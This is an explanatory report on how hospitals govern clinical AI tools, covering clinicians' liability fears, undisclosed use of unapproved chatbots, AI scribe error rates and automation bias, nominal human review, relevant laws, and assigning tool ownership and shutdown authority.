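For *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians at eight institutions between November 2025 and February 2026. None of them knew of a Jordanian law on clinical AI. One psychiatrist compared making AI-assisted decisions to "standing on sand". He expected to be liable if he followed bad advice from an AI, because he was the clinician of record, but could not say whether the hospital or the software company would share the blame.

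A cardiologist thought he would be blamed either way. If he overruled the AI and the patient did badly, people would ask why he had not followed it, and if he followed it and it was wrong, he would still be responsible as the professional. The mock-juror studies suggest he is right about being blamed for overruling it.

An intensive care nurse did not feel able to tell a doctor that an order based on AI might be wrong. She said that "nurses carry risk but not authority". A hospital that waits for nurses to report AI errors would hear little from someone in her position, even if she had never used AI herself.

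The interviews don't show that fear of blame makes staff hide their use of AI. Many participants instead said they would avoid relying on AI, falling back on conventional practice whatever it recommended if there were no clear rules on liability. Some were also imagining tools they had never used, and people may behave differently once a chatbot has saved them time.

### Why AI use may go unrecorded

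Suppose a doctor asks an unapproved chatbot for possible diagnoses, it leaves out a blood clot in the lung, and she misses the clot too. When she reports the delayed diagnosis, she has to decide whether to mention the chatbot. The table shows how the incentives could lead her not to mention it, and how strong the evidence is for each step.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| She answers for the result whether or not the hospital approved the tool | Fairly good for approved tools, but the cases and experiments did not test unapproved ones |
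| Mentioning the chatbot adds a cost | Experiments show a loss of professional standing, while the effect in court depends on what the AI advised |
| Nobody is likely to find out | Indirect: the chat is on her own phone, and few injuries lead to lawsuits |
| She leaves the chatbot out of the report | Plausible, but no study here observed clinicians making this choice |
| The safety team does not learn that AI was involved | Follows unless the team asks or finds other records |

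On the third step, NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* reports that lawyers are reassured partly because few negligent injuries become claims and software-related claims are scarce. The fourth step is the weakest. The VA's incident reports don't mention AI, but that doesn't settle the matter because the form had no question about AI.

A little algebra shows why threats may not bring AI use into the open. Let d be the cost to the doctor of owning up, including discipline and lost reputation. Let p be the chance that the hospital finds out anyway, and c the extra penalty for having hidden it. Owning up costs d. Staying silent costs p × (d + c) on average. Owning up is therefore cheaper only if:

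c > d × (1 − p) / p

To deter staff from hiding AI use, a hospital with a 5% chance of finding out must make the extra penalty for hiding it more than 19 times the harm they would face from owning up. With a 50% chance, the extra penalty only has to exceed that harm. Doubling the punishment for using an unapproved tool also doubles most of the harm from owning up. This may deter some staff from using the tool, but it gives those who carry on more reason to hide it. The Ontario hospital ran this risk when it warned staff of large fines after its transcription breach.

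The formula leaves out conscience and concern for the next patient, so some staff will report even when it predicts they will stay silent. Still, it suggests that a hospital should make the consequences of owning up milder and detection more likely before it raises penalties.

### Making it safer to report

Nobody appears to have tested whether any remedy increases honest reporting of clinical AI use, so the best evidence comes from older reporting systems. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared hospital nursing units and found that those with more open leadership recorded more medication errors, which she attributed to staff being more willing to report them. The study covered only eight units, so it is suggestive at best, but it shows why a hospital should not treat a rise in AI reports as a failure.

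In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the controllers who filed them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from the aviation safety network GAIN. The law also made reporting compulsory, so these protections may not explain the whole increase.

Protection won't help if staff do not realise that an event is worth reporting. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospital staff had reported only 14% of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients. Staff had not considered another 62% reportable. A question about AI on the incident form could reduce this problem. It should appear on every report, with "don't know" as an option, because a nurse may be unable to tell whether a colleague's note came from an AI scribe. The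 safety team needs to know which tool was involved and what it produced, but it rarely needs to pass the reporter's name to a manager.

Software can label AI-written text automatically, so disclosure depends less on staff having the courage to speak up. An AI scribe could mark the passages it drafted and keep the original draft, so an investigator could compare it with the approved note. But text a doctor copies from her own phone would carry no label. Some clinicians may also delete labels if they think colleagues will respect them less for using AI, so the software should keep its own record of what it wrote.

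Labels and incident reports also differ in who can see them. Under a 2005 federal law, American hospitals can send safety reports to specialist organisations, and patients' lawyers generally can't obtain these reports, though they can obtain the medical record. A doctor might therefore be more willing to tell the safety team about AI use than to write it in the notes. The hospital should explain to her who can see each, but it shouldn't use confidential reports to conceal an error from the patient.

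A temporary amnesty could help a hospital find out which unapproved tools its staff use. For a set period, such as six weeks, anyone could declare a tool without facing discipline for past use. The hospital would then approve the tool, offer an alternative or explain why staff had to stop using it. If it simply banned every declared tool, few staff would come forward next time. An amnesty can't cancel duties to people outside the hospital. If a nurse reveals that she pasted patients' names into a public chatbot, the hospital may still have to notify a regulator and the patients, and it should tell staff this before they declare anything.

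### Does protection excuse recklessness?

Patients could reasonably object that a doctor who took a dangerous shortcut should not escape punishment by filling in a form. Safety specialists answer with a "just culture", in which managers respond to what a person did, not to how badly things turned out. In the version developed by David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, managers console someone who made an honest error, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit, and discipline someone who was reckless.

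A doctor who reads an AI scribe's draft carefully but overlooks a wrong drug name has made an error. A doctor who has gradually stopped reading routine notes because nothing has ever gone wrong has a risky habit. A doctor who knows that the scribe is confusing two drugs and keeps approving prescriptions unread is reckless. All three could send the same wrong name to the pharmacy, so managers who judged only by whether a patient was harmed could punish the careful doctor and miss the reckless one.

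It can be hard to tell habit from recklessness, because the difference depends on what the doctor knew. The hospital may also have caused the habit by leaving no time for checks, in which case coaching her will achieve little. Managers would have to apply the same test to a consultant and a nurse, and the Jordanian nurse might doubt that they would. They can make the test more predictable by publishing worked examples in advance, including what happens to someone who keeps using a forbidden tool after an amnesty ends. A person who does this without a good reason no longer needs reassurance to speak up, and the hospital can discipline them without breaking its promise to the others.

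## How required human review becomes a signature

When a reviewer misses an error, managers can't tell whether she was careless or unlucky unless the hospital has decided what a review involves. Suppose a hospital approves an AI scribe on condition that a clinician reviews every note. It doesn't give her time for the review, name a source to check the note against, or decide which errors she should be able to catch. The record system stores only her signature, so she can meet the condition just by signing. The hospital then has an approved tool with no working check on what it writes.

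A clinician bypasses review only when her review is nominal, meaning she signs the note without examining it. She can also read a wrong note and still sign it because of automation bias or an honest mistake, and the signature looks the same in both cases.

### The steps of a real review

For example, a doctor might tell a patient to stop one blood pressure drug and come back for a blood test. To review the scribe's draft, she has to recall the visit, compare the draft with a source, look for omissions, correct any errors, and sign.

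Doctors remember a visit best straight after it, but many finish their notes later. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors at UC Davis Health in California who agreed to rate their AI drafts did so a median of 3.9 hours after seeing the patient. By then, a doctor may have seen a dozen other people and may be relying on the draft to remember what happened.

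The doctor could check the draft against the transcript, but this is slow. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) used primary care consultations that averaged about 110 sentences, which the AI turned into notes of about 29. At ten words a sentence and 240 words a minute, the doctor would need more than four and a half minutes to read one transcript and about an hour and a half to read 20, so she will probably check the draft against her memory instead.

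Even the transcript can mislead a doctor if an interpreter made a mistake. In the simulated visits in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe repeated 11 of 20 interpreter errors in its notes and another repeated 12. When the interpreter had misstated the patient's words, one scribe repeated the error eight times out of ten and the other every time. If the doctor didn't speak the patient's language, the note would match what she had understood from the interpreter.

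Checking for omissions is a separate task because the draft doesn't show where a symptom is missing. The reviewer would have to list the important points before reading it, or go back to the transcript. This step is easy to skip, yet the UC Davis doctors found omissions in 18% of the drafts they rated and invented content in 11.5%.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The analysis found that physicians may spend longer editing an AI reply than writing one themselves. A doctor in a hurry might fix a wrong dose but leave a wrong date in the reply.

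Signing takes a clinician a moment, and it is the only step that lets her move on. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) analysed posts about AI scribes from 162 threads on clinicians' Reddit forums. One contributor thought that productivity-based pay discourages proofreading, and another admitted that careful review doesn't always happen. The posts are anonymous and can't show how common this is.

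*Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* (Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 UC Davis physicians. Many described their approach as "trust but verify", but some doubted that their colleagues were verifying. All users had to watch an 11-minute training video before using the scribe, but some paid it little attention.

### What doctors miss in experiments

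In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of these, and only one doctor dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that some of the errors had serious safety implications. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

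Epocrates adds that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word. If that range covers the four drafts separately, seven to nine of the 20 doctors sent each one unedited. Since 13 to 15 doctors failed to fix each error, at least four must have edited each draft but left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't prove that the doctor reviewed the draft well.

The patients were fictitious, which may have made the doctors less careful. The study also had no group writing replies without AI, so it doesn't show whether patients would have received better answers that way.

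*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether wrong advice also misleads doctors who have learned to question AI. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

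Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All the physicians had been trained, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

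An AI tool's good track record may make reviewers worse at their job. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
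|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A doctor learns a similar lesson from an AI scribe that gets a hundred notes right, though over weeks rather than in one sitting. Real products are also wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which could make doctors even less likely to expect errors.

Doctors and software can make the same mistake independently, so some of the agreement in such experiments isn't due to the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) could measure this because the software generated suggestions in every consultation but displayed them only in some. Thirteen family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. When the software was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first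 diagnoses agreed with it if its suggestions were displayed, and 38.8% did if they were hidden. The 17-point difference might reflect over-reliance, but with so few doctors it could also be chance.

In the same study, doctors listed the right diagnosis among up to three in 62.3% of consultations without the software and 74.6% with it. One author works for the company that makes the software. The cases were also unusually hard, and the comparison group had no other reference sources, both of which would tend to make any assistant look more helpful.

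All of these experiments tested people who engaged with the task, so they measure what doctors miss even when they look. A doctor who signs without looking will miss every error, but none of the experiments measured how often doctors do this.

### What an unedited draft means

Hospitals can count how many drafts go through unchanged, but this isn't necessarily the rate of nominal review. During the UC Davis pilot in July and August 2024, 31 doctors who had volunteered produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. Edit data were available for 960 notes, and the doctors had left 143 of them (14.9%) exactly as the AI wrote them. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%.

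But an unedited draft may be correct. The doctors had no concerns about 68% of the 356 drafts they rated, a far larger share than they left unedited. Many of the edits must have been for style or to add information unavailable to the scribe.

The most worrying notes are those that contained errors and were not edited. In 5.3% of the rated drafts, doctors found an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it. If unedited notes contained such errors at the same rate, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered patients' records with a serious error. The true number would be lower if doctors had usually checked the drafts they left unedited. It could be higher if they missed errors while rating, which is quite possible because they were judging their own visits from memory.

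With patient messages, by contrast, staff often leave AI drafts unused or edit them before sending. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 staff at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts offered to them between October 2023 and August 2024. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots needed to edit nearly all drafts before sending them.

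This is consistent with the simulation by Biro and colleagues, though it looks more reassuring. Clinicians at work can ignore a poor draft and write their own reply, and when they keep a draft, they may edit its greeting without checking its facts. To find out whether review works, a hospital has to check whether doctors correct known errors rather than count the words they change.

### How many serious errors to expect

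Asgari and colleagues provide the most useful figures for estimating how hard a reviewer's task is. They ran 25 consultation transcripts through 18 versions of an AI note-writing process, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

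Of 12,999 note sentences, 1.47% contained a hallucination, and 44% of those were major. A note of 30 sentences would therefore contain, on average:

30 × 0.0147 × 0.44 = 0.19 major hallucinations

Omissions need a different calculation, because the researchers counted them per sentence of the transcript. Doctors judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences, and 16.7% of those omissions were major. At the study's ratio, a 30-sentence note comes from a transcript of about 114 sentences:

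114 × 0.0345 × 0.167 = 0.66 major omissions

Multiplying the omission rate by the note's 30 sentences would give 0.17, about a quarter of the correct figure for omissions. The two kinds of major error add up to 0.85 per note.

The chance that a note has at least one needs an extra assumption, that each sentence is wrong independently of the others:

1 − (1 − 0.0065)³⁰ × (1 − 0.0058)¹¹⁴ = 0.58

So 58% of notes would contain a major error. Real errors probably cluster, since a consultation with three people talking at once can go wrong in several places. The average would still be 0.85, but more of the errors would fall in the same notes and more notes would be clean.

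These averages also hide large differences between versions of the process. The table gives major errors per note.

| Version | Hallucinations | Omissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Extracting facts before writing the note | 1.00 | 1.88 | 2.88 |
| Revised prompt with detailed style rules | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Structured output with style rules | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

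All the prompts used the same model, a 2023 version of GPT-4. Changing the prompt alone could apparently change the error rate by a factor of 30 or more, although each prompt had only 25 notes. A hospital should therefore not assume that two scribes built on the same model are equally safe, or that a scribe stays as safe after an update. The researchers were improving prompts for their own product, so they had an interest in showing that careful prompting works.

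The UC Davis figure of 5.3% is less than a tenth of 58%. The scribe may have been better than the average scribe in those experiments, but the methods also differed. The UC Davis doctors reported a serious error only if it carried a risk of serious harm, and they had no transcript to check the notes against.

More recent tests are hard to compare with either. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video and sound to record simulated medication histories got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or 2%. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* reports a 2026 comparison of 11 scribes with 18 human note-takers. Thirty raters who didn't know which notes were AI-written gave the human notes higher overall scores in all five recorded cases. But they scored quality, and a well-organised note can still contain a wrong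 dose.

### Laws that depend on human review

Some laws waive a requirement if a human reviews the AI's output. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must carry a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it. The law covers communications with patients, not notes in the record.

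Clinics have reason to want the exemption, because patients tend to think less of doctors who use AI. The easiest way to get it is to have a doctor sign quickly. A doctor who signs without reading has not met the legal condition, but the patient can't tell and a regulator would struggle to prove it. The law does not set a time, method or standard for the review.

The exemption has a drawback even when doctors are honest. Suppose one of the doctors in Biro's simulation had read a faulty draft carefully and still missed the error. The message could lawfully go out with no notice, and the patient would have one less reason to question it.

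Still, there is a decent argument for exempting reviewed messages from the notice. If every AI-assisted message carried it, a clinic would gain nothing under the law by paying a doctor to review them, and patients might soon ignore the notice. Lawmakers could keep some of the incentive for review, and withhold less from patients, by requiring a different notice for reviewed messages, such as one naming both the AI and the doctor who checked its draft.

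The European Union's AI Act places more of the responsibility on the people who set the conditions for review. Gaube and colleagues explain that Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't remove. Manufacturers must design these systems so that an overseer can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign overseers with suitable training and authority.

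Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of human control. The Act addresses that problem more directly than the Californian law, but neither law specifies how many minutes a review should take. The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices, and a scribe that only summarises would probably fall outside them.

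### Links to the source

An AI scribe could link each sentence of a note to the part of the conversation it came from. The doctor could then check a doubtful statement in seconds, without reading the whole transcript. Researchers have tested a related idea for medical questions, linking each AI answer to guidelines, textbooks or case reports.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with doctors correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones.

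The sources seemed to make both good and bad advice more persuasive. The table shows what doctors did when they and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

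Doctors almost always resisted a wrong answer that had no apparent support, but usually gave in when it had some. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so the doctors may have given in partly because those questions were harder. The researchers also didn't test a version of the AI without sources, so the experiment can't show whether links do more good than harm overall.

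Links should work better for notes, because it is easier to check whether a patient said she takes 5 mg than whether a guideline supports a treatment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, supports this indirectly by citing research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to verify. But anything the scribe leaves out of the note has no link, and major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one in the study by Asgari and colleagues. The software would also have to highlight parts of the conversation that the note doesn't refer to.

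### Checks on drugs, doses and diagnoses

A hospital could ask doctors to confirm the riskiest items one by one and skim the rest, since errors tend to cluster. Of the 36 items that the video scribe recorded wrongly, 16 concerned a drug's name, strength or form. The scribe also recorded a patient's prawn allergy as no known allergy. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, major hallucinations were most common in the plan, where other staff might act on them directly.

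The drawback is again that this approach can miss omissions. Only 10% of the major omissions belonged in the part of the note with the plan and the information given to the patient, while 55% concerned the patient's current problem. A doctor who confirmed every drug but skimmed the history would miss most of those. She could catch some of them by saying the main symptoms and decisions aloud before opening the draft, then checking that the draft includes each one.

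### Warnings and alert fatigue

Software can also warn the doctor when a draft looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and traffic-light colour based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

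This is one of the few remedies supported by a randomised trial, but the trial tested the two cues together, so either might account for most of the effect. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than genuine ones, since models trained on similar text can share a mistake. A wrong draft with a green light could be more dangerous than one with no light.

Frequent false warnings cause alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to alerts because most of them are pointless. As an invented but plausible example, suppose a checking program flags 80% of sentences with a major hallucination and wrongly flags 5% of the others. At the average error rate found by Asgari and colleagues, a doctor with 20 notes of 30 sentences each would see about 33 flags in a shift, of which three would be correct.

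If the scribe improved to two major hallucinations in 25 notes, as in the best version in the table above, only one flag in 24 would be real. The checker would work as well as before, but the doctor would have more reason to ignore it. A hospital that buys a better scribe should make the checker less sensitive or limit it to the most dangerous items, even though it will then catch fewer errors. The Israeli radiologist who filtered out bleeding alerts at night made a similar trade-off alone.

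### Second reviews, time and volume

A second reviewer can find errors that the first reviewers missed by comparing a sample of signed notes with their transcripts, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 1% of signed notes still contain a serious error, a check of 20 notes has an 82% chance of finding none. The hospital would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A department could reach that number over several months, though it would take longer to learn anything about an individual doctor.

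Hospitals could learn more from fewer cases by giving doctors practice drafts with known errors, much as Biro and colleagues did, and counting how many errors they catch. These drafts would have to be kept strictly separate from real records. The doctors would know they were taking a test, so the result would show what they can catch when they try.

Extra checks also need time. In a two-month pilot, UC Davis asked 31 volunteers to rate 20 drafts each. They completed 356 of the 620 ratings despite regular reminders, even though the form took a median of only 38 seconds to fill in. If volunteers did little more than half of such a short task, a hospital shouldn't expect busy staff to keep up a longer one for years without protected time.

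Limiting the number of drafts may be easier to arrange. The New York system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that staff never answered, which gave them extra text to look at for no benefit. It could have produced drafts only on request. Refining the prompts raised the share of drafts that staff used from 12% to 20%, so fewer were wasted. None of these studies measured whether protected time or a cap on drafts leads doctors to catch more errors, so the case for both rests on general evidence about workload.

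### When less review might be safer

Human review can make a good tool's results worse, because reviewers also reject correct output. Chanda and colleagues report enough data to calculate what would have happened if the doctors had accepted every answer the AI gave.

| Method | Correct answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| Doctors after seeing the AI's answer | 608 (82.6%) |
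| Accepting the AI's answer every time | 644 (87.5%) |

The doctors got 31 answers right by keeping their own answer when the AI was wrong. But they rejected correct advice 61 times when their own answer was wrong, and six more times they changed a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI was right. On these questions, reviewing the AI's answers did more harm than good. The AI ran on a mid-range model, and a stronger one would probably have widened the gap.

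This is a serious argument, and it will apply to more tools as they improve. It is stronger when review is nominal, because signing without checking adds no safety and may lead a pharmacist or the next doctor to check less. A hospital that openly dropped the requirement would at least have to decide how else to catch errors.

The argument is much weaker for notes. The dermatology questions included everything needed to answer them, whereas an AI scribe works from the audio of the visit. The doctor examined the patient, saw him limping and knows which drug she meant when she mumbled its name. Human note-takers also wrote better notes than the AI scribes in the 2026 comparison.

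Tools are the best candidates for lighter review when they have all the relevant information, make only rare and mild errors, and produce output that something else will check. A hospital could test lighter review by randomly assigning a tool's output to full review or none and comparing the errors that remain. It should label unreviewed text so that the next reader knows nobody has checked details such as doses.

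## How hospitals can assign authority and keep approved tools usable

A hospital that wants to reduce review of an AI tool's output needs someone with the authority to make that decision and to reverse it if errors get through. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) drew on discussions with health system leaders, developers and regulators, and concluded that clear accountability for each tool is essential but often lacking. Even in a hospital with an AI committee and a detailed policy, a nurse who sees a tool make a dangerous mistake may not know whom to call.

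### A mandate for one tool

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that drafts discharge summaries, in which hospital doctors explain to a patient's GP what happened and what care the patient still needs. The tool drafts each summary from the patient's record, and the discharging doctor checks and signs it. The medical wards discharge 30 patients a day, or about 900 a month. The hospital and its figures are fictional.

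The hospital names a consultant on the medical wards as clinical owner and an IT manager as technology owner. Joyce and colleagues describe a similar pairing of one person who understands the clinical work and another who understands the tool. They think a hospital needs its own technology owner even when a vendor supplies the software. They also recommend that a separate governance team oversee the owners, if possible one that includes neither of them. A consultant who campaigned for the tool, for example, may be slow to see its faults.

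The owners then write a list of uses, which the hospital's AI committee approves.

| Status | Use of the discharge tool |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Drafting a summary from the record for the discharging doctor to check and sign |
| Conditional | Listing medicines, if a pharmacist has confirmed the list |
| Conditional | Drafting a plain-language version for the patient, if a doctor checks that too |
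| Forbidden | Suggesting treatment or follow-up that is not in the record |
| Forbidden | Sending a summary that the discharging doctor has not signed |

The list names tasks because the same tool can be safe for one task and dangerous for another. The list can't cover every task, so staff also need someone to ask. The hospital chooses a senior pharmacist whom the wards already ring about discharge medicines, and she promises to answer within one working day. If she took a month, doctors would probably try a new use before asking.

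The owners will review the tool after three months and then once a year. If they miss a review, the medical director has to explain why to the board. The tool stays on in the meantime, because switching it off automatically would penalise the wards for the missed review and could send doctors to an unapproved chatbot.

Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory that records each tool's purpose, intended users, conditions of use and accountable person. The hospital could also display the list of uses and the pharmacist's number inside the tool, since a doctor discharging a patient is unlikely to search an inventory.

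### Who does the work

| Task | Who does it | Estimated staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the tool and its uses | AI committee | 40 hours, once |
| Check each summary | Discharging doctor | 30 hours a month (2 minutes each) |
| Monitor the tool | Clinical and technology owners | 10 hours a month |
| Answer staff questions | Senior pharmacist | 4 hours a month |
| Stop the tool | Clinical owner by day, duty manager at other times | 1 hour a month, for training |
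| Answer for the result | Discharging doctor for errors that a reasonable check would catch; medical director for the choice of tool, known faults and time to check | 1 hour a month, for reports to the board |

The owners spend most of their ten hours comparing 40 signed summaries with the patients' records. This would reveal a common fault within a month, but could easily miss a rare one. They also need to read incident reports and notices from the vendor.

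If the tool saves ten minutes of writing per summary, it saves 150 hours a month. Checking takes 30 of those hours and the other monthly tasks take 16, which leaves 104.

Managers can use the last row to see whom to question inside the hospital, but a patient can still sue the doctor. The row also makes the medical director responsible for things the doctor doesn't control.

### When the owner is asleep

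At two in the morning, a doctor preparing the next day's discharges notices that two drafts leave out blood thinners the patients should keep taking. The clinical owner is asleep and the pharmacist has gone home. The doctor can correct her own drafts, but colleagues on other wards may be signing drafts with the same fault.

The hospital therefore lets the duty manager, who is always on site, switch the tool off. Any clinician can ask her to do so, and the written trigger is the same serious error appearing in two drafts. Doctors then write summaries themselves until the clinical owner and the governance team agree to restart the tool.

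The manager doesn't need to be sure that the fault is real. A one-day pause costs the doctors eight minutes per summary after allowing for checking, or four hours in total. Suppose a real fault would affect one draft in ten and doctors would catch half of those. One and a half faulty summaries would go out that day. If the hospital would spend 20 hours of doctors' time to prevent one faulty summary, and p is the chance that the fault is real, a pause is worthwhile when:

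p × 1.5 × 20 > 4

This gives p > 0.13, so she should stop the tool even if she thinks it is probably a false alarm. The threshold would be higher for software that finds strokes, because patients could be harmed while it was off.

*Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (Joseph, 2025) proposes monitoring software that alerts a clinical owner when performance drops and can automatically restore an earlier version if a safety measure crosses its limit. But software that tracks overall accuracy might not detect a missing blood thinner, so the hospital would still need the duty manager.

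### When an update adds treatment suggestions

Six months later the vendor updates the tool, and a panel of suggested treatments appears beside each draft. The list of uses forbids this, but a doctor who sees the panel in an approved tool could reasonably think the hospital wanted it there.

The technology owner switches the panel off that day, and the clinical owner tells the wards why. If the hospital wants the suggestions, the AI committee must assess them as a new use and determine whether they make the tool a medical device. If the vendor can't remove the panel, the owners must restore the old version or stop using the tool.

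A hospital's contract can require the vendor to give advance notice of updates and provide a way to turn off new functions. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend clear channels between vendors and the people who monitor a tool, so that news of a model change can prompt an unscheduled check.

The update may also have changed the drafts. Staff at Stanford Health Care keep a set of test cases for each automated task, with answers that clinicians have settled, and rerun the set whenever the underlying model changes (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*). If the discharge tool's update introduced an error into 5% of drafts, a set of 50 test cases would have a 92% chance of producing at least one draft with the error. If the error affected only 1% of drafts, the chance would be 39%.

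This method suits a tool with one fixed task. Stanford's ChatEHR also has an open chat window inside the patient record, and Shah and colleagues found that no set of test cases could anticipate everything users would ask. They instead monitor it by analysing its logs and users' feedback.

### Central, local and mixed authority

The fictional hospital has one committee and one pair of owners, but larger organisations also have to decide how much authority to keep at the centre. According to UTS's *Designing AI governance structures*, a guide for organisations in general, central control brings consistency but can create bottlenecks, while local control allows faster responses but can become fragmented. Central control seems to be more common in American academic medicine. *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* found that 22 of 36 institutions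 made decisions about generative AI from the top down, and only three described another method, such as a mix of central and local decisions.

CommonSpirit's committee has 25 members from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, also has a central committee. In its first year, the committee registered, evaluated and monitored 26 AI models and reviewed 33 nomograms (statistical tools for predicting a patient's outcome), according to Scottsdale Institute's *Responsible AI Governance in Oncology at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center* (2025). *Responsible Artificial Intelligence governance in oncology* (2025) describes an "Express Pass" for selected models.

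Intermountain leaves AI decisions to teams in each area. It also added AI to the charter of every existing board committee, the American Hospital Association reports, so those teams still have senior oversight.

NYU Langone is an older example of a mixed model. A central committee oversaw the alerts and prompts in the record system, and each one had an operational owner (*Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19*). The central team could send owners a link to data on how often their alert appeared, ask them to review it, and track whether they had. Similarly, the Brussels hospital with an assistant inside its records got authorisation from its medical leadership but relied on a network of physician "champions" across specialties to help develop the tool (Griot and colleagues).

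| Health system | Who decides | Published figures | What the figures leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSpirit | Central committee | 260 active tools and 17 rejected proposals | How long decisions took, and whether staff used rejected tools anyway |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering | Central committee, with a quicker route for some models | 26 models and 33 nomograms in a year | Whether staff followed the committee's decisions |
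| Stanford Health Care | Central executive committee | 1,075 trained users and 23,000 chat sessions in three months; an estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary | How many errors clinicians caught, and whether they used outside chatbots less |
| Intermountain | Teams in each area | 30-day target for decisions | How often teams met it, and whether they judged similar tools alike |
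| NYU Langone | Central committee with local owners | A system for tracking reviews of alerts | Whether owners' reviews changed how staff responded |

Stanford provides the most informative figures. Shah and colleagues counted a statement as a hallucination if the record did not support it and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it. By these definitions, an average summary contained more than two unsupported statements. Use of ChatEHR still grew, reaching over 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to the Shah Lab, so a tool can become popular under central authority. But the figures from the five systems don't measure bypassing, so they can't show which structure reduces it.

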